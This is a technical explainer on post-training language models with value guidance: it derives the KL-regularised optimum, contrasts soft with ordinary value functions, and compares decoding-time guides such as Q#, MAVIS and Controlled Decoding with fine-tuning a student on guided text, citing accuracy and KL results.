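# Value guidance for language models: fine-tuning it into the weights or applying it during decoding

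## The improved model that both routes aim at

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples one and appends it to the text. The model learns these probabilities from large collections of text, but developers usually want something narrower than plausible text, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems or answers that people rate highly. Post-training is the general name for the work of moving the model's output toward such goals.

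Value guidance is a form of post-training that leaves the original network, the base model, unchanged. A separate learned function, the guide, scores partial responses and reweights the base model's next-token probabilities towards continuations that tend to produce good results. Fine-tuning, the more familiar alternative, changes the weights themselves. One version trains a student, a network that behaves like the base model and the guide together but runs alone. Both routes can aim at the same improved model, which has an exact formula under the usual assumptions.

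### Prefixes and rewards

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give a standard description of the setting. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_0, y_1, \dots$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Generation is therefore a sequence of next-token choices. At step $t$, the model conditions on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Generation stops at a special end-of-sequence token or, in practice, at a length limit.

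The reward $r(x,y)$ arrives only at that stop, and every earlier token earns zero. The reward may come from a checker that compares the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate the response. One number after several hundred tokens does not directly show which token spoiled the response. A value function helps by assigning a number to each prefix according to how well the response is likely to turn out from there. "How well" can sensibly be defined in more than one way, and the choice matters a good deal.

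### Reward minus a price for drift

When the reward is a learned approximation, training that only maximises reward can exploit the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty on distance from a reference model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the improved model in the region where the reward model had training data and where the language is known to be reasonable. Replacing the reward model with an exact checker removes much of the worry about reward errors, but not all of the worry about unreasonable language. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for training guides, also credits the penalty with limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

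The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

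The regularisation strength $\eta$ (also written $\beta$ or $\lambda$) is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence from the base model. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio inside the KL is a sum over tokens. The penalty therefore accrues at every token, while the reward is given only at the end of the response.

Only a little algebra separates this objective from its solution. Move the reward inside the logarithm, and $J(\pi)$ becomes $-\eta$ times the average of $\ln \pi(y\mid x) - \ln\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}\big)$. The second term is almost the log of a probability distribution, except that its weights do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r(x,y)/\eta}]$, fixes that, and gives

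$$J(\pi) = \eta \ln Z(x) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write the objective in this form. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum and $\eta \ln Z(x)$ is the highest achievable score on prompt $x$. Any other model falls short by exactly $\eta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

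An operation called tilting produces $\pi^*$. It multiplies each response's probability under the base model by the exponential of its score divided by $\eta$, then renormalises. Suppose a checker scores correct answers 1 and all others 0, and the base model answers correctly 5% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, tilting multiplies the weight of every correct response by about 2.7, and $\pi^*$ is correct 12.5% of the time. At $\eta = 0.3$, that rises to roughly 60%. At $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000 and $\pi^*$ is correct 99.9% of the time.

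Tilting preserves the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward, so if the base model writes one correct proof twice as often as another, the optimum does too. Dai and Du note that with a 0-or-1 reward, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on the response being correct as $\eta$ goes to zero. Because tilting multiplies the base model's probabilities, a response with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward, and $\pi^*$ can only redistribute probability among responses the base model could already write.

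### The same optimum, one token at a time

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ by listing all responses and reweighting them. A model has to produce it token by token, which requires the probability of each next token under $\pi^*$. To get it, fix a prefix and a candidate token, and add up the tilted weights of every response that begins that way. The result is the base model's probability of the token times an average over the base model's own completions:

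$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\eta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{\le t}\right].$$

Define the soft value of a token as $\eta$ times the log of that average,

$$Q^*(x, y_{<t}, y_t) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\eta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{\le t}\right],$$

and the guided next-token rule takes its usual form:

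$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,e^{Q^*(x, y_{<t}, y_t)/\eta}.$$

The soft value of a prefix, $V^*$, is the same log-average taken before the next token is chosen, and $e^{V^*/\eta}$ is the constant that makes the next-token probabilities sum to one. At the prompt, $V^*$ equals $\eta \ln Z(x)$, the best achievable score from the previous derivation. At later prefixes, $V^*$ is likewise the highest expected reward, net of the KL penalty, obtainable from that point on.

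The left-hand side of this identity describes the best possible behaviour from here on, but the right-hand side involves only samples from the base model. We can therefore find out what the optimal model would achieve without running it or even having it. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how this quantity changes with $\eta$. When $\eta$ is very large, the log-average approaches the base model's mean reward, because the penalty for moving away from the base model is too large. As $\eta$ shrinks, the log-average rises towards the maximum reward.

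The identity depends on the fact that appending a given token to a given prefix always yields the same longer prefix. In a general decision problem, an action leads to a random next state, so its soft value is the immediate reward plus the plain average of $V^*$ over the possible next states. In text, each token leads to only one next state, so the soft value of a token is the soft value of the prefix it creates. Zhou and colleagues substitute this into the recursion repeatedly, from the last token back to the first, which reduces the recursion to one log-average over complete responses.

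The collapse fails when transitions are random. Dai and Du point out that reweighting whole trajectories then also shifts the environment's random outcomes towards favourable ones, which no choice of actions can do. Suppose success has a 5% chance and a reward of 1, failure has a reward of 0, and $\eta = 0.1$. If the 5% is the base model's probability of choosing the right token, a better model can choose it nearly every time, and the soft value is 0.70, which is an expected reward close to 1, minus a penalty for the large shift in probability. If instead the 5% is the chance that an outside tool returns something useful, changing the token probabilities won't help, and the correct value is 0.05, but the log-average formula would still give 0.70. So the identity is exact for ordinary text, but it overstates the value of a prefix when something other than the model introduces randomness partway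 through the response.

### Soft values against ordinary values

An alternative to $Q^*$ is the ordinary value, $Q^{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r \mid x, y_{\le t}]$, which is the expected reward if the base model finishes the response without guidance. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines its value function this way and combines it with a frozen model's token scores. The resulting rule has almost the same form as the one above, with $Q^{\text{ref}}$ in place of $Q^*$.

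Tilting by the ordinary value, $Q^{\text{ref}}$, would be optimal if a developer could steer only one token and then had to hand the response back to the base model. Controlled Decoding's objective has this one-step character, since its KL penalty applies only to the next token. But a guide keeps steering after that token, and the ordinary value of a prefix doesn't account for the later steering.

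Zhou and colleagues built a small example to show how much ordinary and soft values can differ. A response starts with a choice between a left and a right branch, and the right branch leads to one more choice. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and a reward of 0 with probability 0.95. The ordinary values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, so the ordinary rule favors left. The soft value of left is also 0.1, because its reward is constant. The soft value of right is $\eta \ln(0.05\,e^{1/\eta} + 0.95)$.

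Zhou and colleagues leave the base model's first choice and the value of $\eta$ as symbols. Suppose the first choice is even and $\eta = 0.1$. The ordinary rule gives left a weight of $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ and right a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, which sends about 38% of the probability right. Under the soft rule left keeps its 2.72 while right gets about 1,102, and about 99.8% goes right. Other settings of $\eta$ show the pattern:

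| η | Soft value of the right branch | Probability of going right, ordinary values | Probability of going right, soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 44% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 38% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 27% | above 99.9% |

When the penalty for drift is high, the rules barely differ. Above $\eta \approx 0.73$, the soft rule also leans left, because the penalty for picking out a one-in-twenty path exceeds the gain. As guidance gets stronger, the rules move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the ordinary rule always goes left and gets 0.1, while the soft rule always goes right and gets 1.

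At the example's second choice, both rules behave identically, because only the final reward remains and the two values agree. Over both choices, with $\eta = 0.1$, the ordinary rule reaches an expected reward of 0.44 and the soft rule 0.997. After subtracting the KL penalty, the scores are 0.32 and 0.63, compared with 0.075 for the base model. Ordinary values therefore still produce a large improvement, but they reach only about half of the achievable score.

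Zhou and colleagues also argue from the tree that ordinary values can produce a larger KL divergence, but the argument needs a qualification. As $\eta$ goes to zero, they give the divergence as $\ln(1/p_L)$ for the ordinary rule and $\ln(1/p_R)$ for the soft one, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. These expressions cover only the first choice, and choosing the rewarded path on the right adds $\ln 20$, about 3.0, to the soft rule's total. Their condition that $p_L$ be much smaller than $p_R$ therefore has to mean more than twenty times smaller. If the base model is equally likely to go left or right and $\eta = 0.1$, the ordinary rule has the smaller KL, 1.16 against 3.65. Comparing the rules at equal KL is cleaner. Raising $\eta$ to about 0.26 for the soft rule lowers its KL to 1.16, and its reward is then 0.53, against 0.44 for the ordinary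 rule.

The order of the branches in the tree can reverse only because the reward has intermediate levels. With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the ordinary value of a token is the probability $p$ that the base model goes on to finish correctly, and the soft value is $\eta\ln(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\eta})$. The soft value rises whenever $p$ does, so the two always rank tokens the same way, but they differ in how strongly they favour the better token. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and one token has a 5% chance of success while another has 90%. The soft rule multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by about 18, the ratio of the two chances, while the ordinary rule multiplies them by about 4,900. On mathematics problems scored this way, ordinary values should therefore go wrong mostly by concentrating on tokens that already look safe, which moves the model further from the base model than the reward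 justifies.

Soft values are the right target, but they can be hard to learn because rare successes dominate the log-average. About 36% of the time, a sample of twenty base-model completions from the right branch would contain no successes. The estimated soft value would then be 0 instead of the true 0.70, while the estimate of the ordinary value would be off by only 0.05. This difficulty grows as $\eta$ shrinks.

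### Two places to do the tilting

Taking logarithms turns the guided rule into an addition:

$$\ln \pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{Q^*(x, y_{<t}, y_t) - V^*(x, y_{<t})}{\eta}.$$

A server can do this addition during generation. For each new token, it runs the base model, scores the candidate continuations with the guide, adds those scores divided by $\eta$ to the base model's log-probabilities, renormalises and samples. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of such rules as a base log-probability plus a weighted score for the extended prefix, and observes that the methods in use differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

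Alternatively, a developer can train a network to output the sum directly. The form of a language model allows this. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the raw scores any language model assigns to next tokens are the optimal soft values for some reward, if $Q^*$ is defined to include the base model's log-probability (though that reward need not be well behaved). A student whose scores equal the base model's plus $Q^*/\eta$, up to a constant for each prefix, would be $\pi^*$ without a guide. The developer can train the student towards these scores on text written by the guided model or on targets computed from the values.

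Dai and Du describe the decision as one about when to do the computation. Fine-tuning does extra computation once, during training, so that every later response needs less. Computing the tilt at inference adds computation for every input but can take a new reward without retraining the generator. Neither route reaches $\pi^*$ exactly in practice, because a learned guide misjudges some prefixes and a student only approximates its target. Both failures can be measured on the same scale, since a model's shortfall on the objective is $\eta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, whichever route produced it.

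## Guiding a frozen model and retraining only the guide

The base model can supply all the data for training the guide that steers it during generation. A developer samples complete responses from the base model, scores them, and trains a second network, the guide, to predict the final score from a partial response. Later rounds can improve the guide with new data, including text that the guided model writes. The base model's weights stay fixed throughout.

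### Training on base-model rollouts

Researchers call a complete sampled response a rollout. Every prefix along a rollout can take the final reward as its label, so one 300-token solution gives 300 training examples. Each label is crude, because a prefix from which the base model succeeds half the time gets a 0 or a 1 rather than 0.5. But squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average label over similar prefixes, and that average is the ordinary value.

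Controlled Decoding (2023) set this pattern for later work. Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), which Han, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, also learns ordinary values but computes its labels with TD(λ). This rule mixes the final reward with the guide's own predictions at later prefixes of the same response. The mixing reduces noise, but it also copies errors in those predictions into the labels for earlier prefixes. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can destabilise training. It instead samples several continuations of the same prefix and averages their final rewards, which requires more generation but keeps the guide's predictions out of its own labels.

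### Scoring tokens or blocks of text

The guided rule needs a value for every candidate next token, and Llama 3, the model family in most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A guide can output all these values at once, or it can read the prefix with one candidate appended and output a single number. Zhou and colleagues tried both for Q#, and the single-number version did about one percentage point better on held-out mathematics problems, perhaps because it uses more computation on each candidate.

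Running that version over a whole vocabulary would be too slow. But the base model gives nearly all of its probability to a few tokens, and in preliminary tests, scoring only the 20 most likely tokens worked about as well as scoring them all. Zhou and colleagues feed the guide the prefix and the 20 candidates together and stop the candidates from attending to one another, so one forward pass returns 20 separate values.

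Tokens outside the shortlist need a separate rule. MAVIS drops them and renormalises over its top 15. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives them the value of the current prefix, as if choosing one would not change the expected value. This keeps rare tokens available, but the guide provides no information about which of them are good.

A guide can also score blocks of text. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base model drafts several continuations of a fixed length and the server keeps the one with the highest value. Liu and colleagues use beam search. The base model writes $B$ continuations of each of $B$ partial responses, the guide scores all $B^2$ results, and the server keeps the best $B$ for the next step. With $B = 4$, the guide scores 16 blocks at every step.

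Choosing the top-ranked block differs from tilting because the base model's probabilities affect only which blocks it drafts, and nothing penalizes KL divergence. Liu and colleagues describe their beam search as omitting the KL constraint, and they use a separate token-sampling rule when they want to control drift.

### Guided text leaves the training data

A guide can be accurate on text the base model tends to write and still fail in use, because guidance changes which prefixes occur. If the guide pushes the model at ten points in a solution onto a continuation that the base model takes one time in five, the base model would take all ten about once in ten million attempts. The training set therefore almost certainly lacks the resulting prefix, and the guide extrapolates its value from other prefixes.

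The guide's errors don't cancel out, because tilting raises the probability of whatever the guide scores highly. The model therefore moves towards prefixes with overestimated values and rarely visits underestimated ones. Collecting more base-model rollouts helps little, since they come from the same distribution as before. The direct remedy is to generate prefixes with the guided model and measure the rewards that follow from them. Zhou and colleagues take this idea from DAgger, an older imitation learning algorithm that adds situations produced by the learner's own behaviour to its training data.

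### How Q# collects its data

A round of Q# goes as follows:

1. Take the current guided model. In the first round no guide exists yet, so the base model takes its place.
2. Draw a random position in the response, and let the guided model write up to that position.
3. Switch to the base model, which finishes the response alone.
4. Score the response, and store the reward as the label for every prefix from the switching point onwards.
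5. Fit the guide to the data from all rounds so far, and start again with the new guided model.

The switch in step 3 keeps the labels correct. The soft value of a prefix is a log-average over the base model's completions, wherever the prefix came from. The guided model can therefore write the prefix, but the base model has to write the rest. If the guided model finished the response, the rewards would already include the benefit of guidance, and converting them to soft values would count that benefit twice. For the same reason, Q# stores no labels for prefixes before the switch.

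The guide learns the same quantity in every round, and only the mix of prefixes changes, so old data remains valid and Q# can keep it. By contrast, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, updates the language model's own weights, and the value network's target changes whenever the model does.

Q# fits the whole distribution of rewards at each prefix, where Controlled Decoding and VAS fit only the average. With a 0-or-1 checker this makes little difference to what the network outputs, because the distribution has a single parameter, the probability $\hat p$ of a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues train it with binary cross-entropy and then convert $\hat p$ to a soft value. For other rewards, the guide can output a histogram with probability $\hat z_i$ on reward level $r_i$, which gives

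$$\hat Q = \eta \ln \sum_i \hat z_i\, e^{r_i/\eta}.$$

The regularisation strength $\eta$ is used only after training, so the same guide works for any $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, though, the exponential magnifies small errors in the guide's predictions. If the base model has no chance of success from some prefix but the guide predicts 0.1%, the soft value at $\eta = 0.1$ is 0.31 instead of 0.

In their mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 responses to each training question and drop the questions where all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. This removes many of the hard questions. For example, if the base model solves a question 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 responses are wrong. For the second round, they add the new data to the old and train a guide from scratch.

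Zhou and colleagues also prove that a slightly modified version of the procedure converges. For 0-or-1 rewards, their bound on the total shortfall over $K$ rounds is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\big) \;\lesssim\; A\left(\sqrt{\beta \sum_{k,h} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]} \;+\; \beta \max \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Here $V^{\pi_k}$ is the score of round $k$'s guided model on the KL-penalised objective, $A$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $h$ runs over positions in the response, and $p$ is the base model's chance of success after a given prefix and next token. The term $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ some papers use for regularisation strength) measures how hard the reward distribution is to learn and includes an allowance for unlucky samples. If $\beta$ stays bounded, the right-hand side grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall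 per round shrinks towards zero.

The main assumption is realizability, meaning that some setting of the guide's parameters reproduces the true reward distribution exactly. Earlier theory for learned value functions usually needed stronger conditions. The modified version also picks a uniformly random token at the switching point, so that the data covers tokens neither model would choose. The practical version skips this step. With $A$ around 128,000 and $1/p$ large on hard problems, the bound is too loose to be useful for a guide after two rounds. It does show that the difficulty comes from prefixes from which the base model rarely succeeds.

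### Accuracy and drift on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues tested Q# on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). The base models have 8 billion parameters, the guide has 1 billion, $\eta$ is 0.1, and Q# runs for two rounds. The Controlled Decoding figures come from Zhou and colleagues' own run. Accuracy is for one sampled response per problem.

| Benchmark, base model | Base accuracy | Controlled Decoding accuracy | Q# accuracy | Controlled Decoding KL | Q# KL |
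|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q# beats Controlled Decoding on accuracy in every row, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. With about 1,300 test problems for GSM8K and 500 for MATH, the sampling error of each accuracy is 1 to 2 points, so no single row is enough to establish that Q# is more accurate. The difference in KL is much clearer, since Controlled Decoding moves two to three times as far from the base model. Ordinary values with a 0-or-1 reward should produce this pattern.

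The results also fall far short of what an exact guide would achieve. At $\eta = 0.1$, exact soft values would raise the success rate on a problem from 1% to 99.6%. The unguided model can already solve many of the problems that the guided model misses. When the unguided Llama 3 8B writes eight solutions to a GSM8K problem and takes the most common answer, it is right 85.8% of the time, against 78.4% for a single guided response. The shortfall must therefore come from the learned values rather than the tilting rule.

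The KL figures also suggest that the learned guides are not exact. With a 0-or-1 reward and $\eta = 0.1$, the exact optimum has a KL from the base model of at most about 6.7 on any problem, and much less on most. Both averages for Q# on MATH are higher than that. On GSM8K with Llama 3, subtracting 0.1 times the KL leaves a score of 0.52 for Q# and 0.14 for Controlled Decoding, compared with 0.69 for the unguided base model, whose KL is zero. An exact guide could not score below the base model, because leaving the base model unchanged is always an option.

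This calculation treats the reported KL as the sum over the whole response, and some of that KL may come from the evaluation's sampling settings (temperature 0.8, with the least likely tokens cut off) rather than the guide. But small errors in the guide could plausibly produce the excess KL. Suppose the guide's estimates of the chance of success for each plausible next token have independent errors of about 20%. Tilting the model's probabilities by those errors adds roughly 0.02 of KL at each position with several plausible next tokens, so 100 such positions add 2 without increasing reward.

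The same guide can rate finished responses. On GSM8K with Llama 3, picking the highest-rated of eight unguided responses gives 85.9% accuracy, and picking from eight guided ones gives 86.0%. On MATH with Llama 3.1, both figures are 54.0%. Token-level guidance therefore adds almost nothing when the guide's ratings are also used to pick a complete response. It helps a little when the ratings are used to weight a majority vote, raising accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 60.6% on MATH.

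A small guide can help a much larger model. A 1-billion-parameter guide raises Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raises it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B gains less, rising from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller guide and 46.7% with the larger one, and its majority-vote accuracy falls slightly.

On validation problems that Zhou and colleagues split off from the training sets, the second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Further rounds brought no major improvement. Each validation set has about 750 problems, so gains of around one point are smaller than the sampling error of a single accuracy measurement, although both are in the expected direction. Using every prefix after the switching point instead of only the first one had a larger effect, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. The coverage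 argument is therefore a stronger reason to retrain the Q# guide on guided text than the second round's measured gains.

### Letting the guided model finish the response

Other methods also retrain a guide over several rounds, but they let the guided model write the whole response. The labels then measure the current guided model's reward, and the methods differ in whether they subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. MAVIS subtracts one. Iterative Value Refinement, by Liu and colleagues, leaves KL out of the labels but keeps the base model's probabilities in the token-sampling rule. According to Carleton and colleagues, Successive Policy Iterations does not constrain KL from the base model.

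MAVIS collects its data in trees. The prompt is the root, the current guided model writes several continuations of it, then several continuations of each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. Segment lengths are random, so the data includes prefixes of every length. The reward model scores the completed responses at the leaves, and each earlier prefix gets the average of what lies beneath it:

$$\text{label} = \text{average over completions } y \text{ of } \left[ R(x,y) - \eta \ln \frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

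where $\pi_i$ is the guided model in round $i$. Each new guide starts from the previous one's weights and then tilts the original base model, so the server only ever runs the latest guide.

The rounds serve a different purpose here than in Q#. In the first round, the base model writes every response, so the log-ratio is zero and the guide learns ordinary values. A model that tilts by ordinary values already makes the last choice in a response correctly. The next guide therefore learns the right value for the choice before that, and later rounds correct the values of earlier choices in the same way. In the worst case this takes as many rounds as the response has tokens, though one round can correct many earlier choices. Q# trains toward the soft value of every prefix from the first round, and its later rounds only widen the range of prefixes in the data.

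Carleton and colleagues prove that each round improves the guided model if the values are exact and $\eta$ stays fixed. In practice, they depart from this theory by varying $\eta$ between rounds, setting the guidance strength separately at decode time, and optionally rescaling the values of the top 15 candidates. The label as printed also penalizes a prefix for the KL of the tokens already written, whereas the theory penalizes only the KL of tokens still to come. This makes the guide more conservative about prefixes the base model rarely produces.

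The comparison with PPO uses Llama 2 7B as the base model and guides of about 1 billion parameters. Carleton and colleagues generated three responses to each of 100 held-out prompts per dataset:

| Objective | MAVIS rounds | MAVIS reward | PPO reward | MAVIS KL | PPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2.11 | 2.10 | 33.2 | 17.8 |
| Harmlessness | 3 | 2.43 | 2.46 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Humour | 2 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
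| Summary quality | 1 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Factual faithfulness | 1 | −0.52 | −0.54 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

MAVIS and PPO reach nearly equal rewards on every objective, so the comparison depends mainly on KL. MAVIS does slightly better on humour and about the same on both summarisation objectives. Its KL is nearly twice PPO's on helpfulness for the same reward, and about 1.5 times PPO's on harmlessness for a slightly lower reward. The stopping rule also favours MAVIS, because training could end as soon as the guided model had both a higher reward and a lower KL than the PPO model. Even so, a small guide on a frozen model reached PPO's reward level within four rounds on every objective.

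The summarisation objectives needed only one round, so ordinary values were enough to match PPO there. Carleton and colleagues conjecture that an assistant can learn openings that reliably lead to good responses, whereas the right early tokens in a summary depend heavily on the post. Response length may matter too. Ordinary values don't account for later steering, and there is less of it in a summary, which stops at 48 tokens, than in an assistant response, which stops at 128.

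### Labels without a KL price

Iterative Value Refinement samples four responses per prompt and labels every prefix with the final reward. It trains the guide on these labels with squared error, then repeats the process with responses from the guided model, usually for two rounds in total. Liu and colleagues argue that the guided model's text is closer to the optimal model's text, so a guide trained on it should be more accurate where accuracy matters. Their argument is informal, and they don't prove convergence.

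Leaving the KL out of the labels changes which continuations score highest. Suppose one continuation always earns 0.8, while another is like the right branch of the earlier two-branch tree, where the base model finds the good path 5% of the time and the soft value at $\eta = 0.1$ is 0.70. If the base model gives both the same probability, the optimal policy chooses the second 27% of the time. But a guided model that already finds the good path earns almost 1 there, so the plain-reward label is almost 1, and tilting the base model by those labels raises the second continuation's probability to 88%. The base model's probabilities still constrain each choice, but the guide's values leave out the KL from later choices.

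In practice the method did well against guides trained only on base-model text. Liu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred each method's dialogue responses to those of the base model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B:

| Method | What it trains | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative Value Refinement | Guide, two rounds | 77.5% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Model weights, on pairs of better and worse responses | 72.5% |
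| Value Augmented Sampling | Guide, base-model text | 68.5% |
| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | Model weights, a regularised relative of DPO | 66.6% |
| Prefix scorer of the Controlled Decoding kind | Guide, base-model text | 64.9% |

The judge is a useful check because the other scores come from the same reward model that labelled the guide's training data. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a model judges responses to general instructions, with a correction for its bias toward long answers. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, Iterative Value Refinement reached a win rate of 26.0% on this benchmark, which was also the highest among the guided methods tested.

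How much of Iterative Value Refinement's advantage over VAS comes from retraining depends on the task. With beam search on dialogue, the average reward was about 2.7 for VAS, 2.8 for Iterative Value Refinement after one round, and 3.1 after two. A third round added about 0.05. On summarisation the figures were about 4.15, 4.25 and 4.3, so most of the small advantage appeared in the first round, before any guided text entered the training data. The dialogue result is the best evidence among these methods that a second round can make a substantial difference, but beam search does not limit KL, so the gain may come with additional drift.

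### When each round builds on the last

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) take successive improvement furthest in *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time*. Their method, Successive Policy Iterations, learns a series of value functions and uses them to direct a search over the base model's output. They describe the result as equivalent to several rounds of policy optimisation on the base model, with no fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4's responses from 30.71% to 43.80%. Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, so the two AlpacaEval results don't show which method is better.

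Carleton and colleagues point out that the method has to keep several value models or distil them into a single averaged one. The reason is easiest to see if each round tilts the model that the previous round produced. After $K$ rounds the tilts have multiplied:

$$\pi_K(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_k(x, y_{\le t})\right).$$

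The server then needs every $V_k$ for every candidate, or one network that approximates their sum or average. A penalty in each round would not control the total drift either, because it would apply only to the distance from the previous round's model. Three rounds with similar values amount to one round with a third of the original $\eta$. For example, if each round gives a token a value advantage of 0.1 at $\eta = 0.1$, three rounds multiply the token's odds by 20, while one round multiplies them by 2.7.

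Q# and MAVIS avoid this build-up because each new guide replaces the old one and tilts the original base model. The equations for Iterative Value Refinement do the same, but the last line of its printed algorithm replaces the base model with the guided model after each round. Following that line as written would multiply the tilts and require keeping the earlier guides running.

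## Fine-tuning on guided responses

The output of a guided model is ordinary text, so a developer can use it as training data. The simplest way to move guidance into the weights is to have the guided model answer a set of prompts and then fine-tune a student on the answers. The student usually starts as a copy of the base model. Repeating this gives a loop known as expert iteration:

1. Run the base model and the guide together on the training prompts.
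2. Optionally, score the finished responses with the true reward and discard the bad ones.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining responses.
4. Put the student in the base model's place, retrain the guide to suit it, and start again.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) credits expert iteration to Anthony and colleagues (2017). It describes the method as alternating between an expert, which uses search to improve one decision at a time, and an apprentice, which generalises those improvements to new situations. Q# also works in rounds, but only its guide changes. In expert iteration the language model changes too, so a guide trained for the old model no longer has the right values for the new one.

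### The likelihood loss

Write $\pi_g$ for the guided model and $\pi_\theta$ for the student. Step 3 minimises the usual next-token loss on guided text:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_g}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_g}\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln\pi_g(y\mid x)$ inside the average splits the loss into two parts,

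$$L(\theta) = H(\pi_g) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_g\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $H(\pi_g)$, the entropy, measures the randomness of the guided model's responses. Training can't change the entropy, and the KL term is zero only when the student equals the guided model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, the result is therefore $\pi_g$ itself, including any mistakes the guide makes. It is the optimum $\pi^*$ only if the guide is exact.

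This loss needs only text from the guide. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a model on successful search trajectories. Its data files include a value estimate for every step, but the loss uses only the prompts and the text of the next step. Training on per-token targets, the subject of the next section, keeps the information this approach discards.

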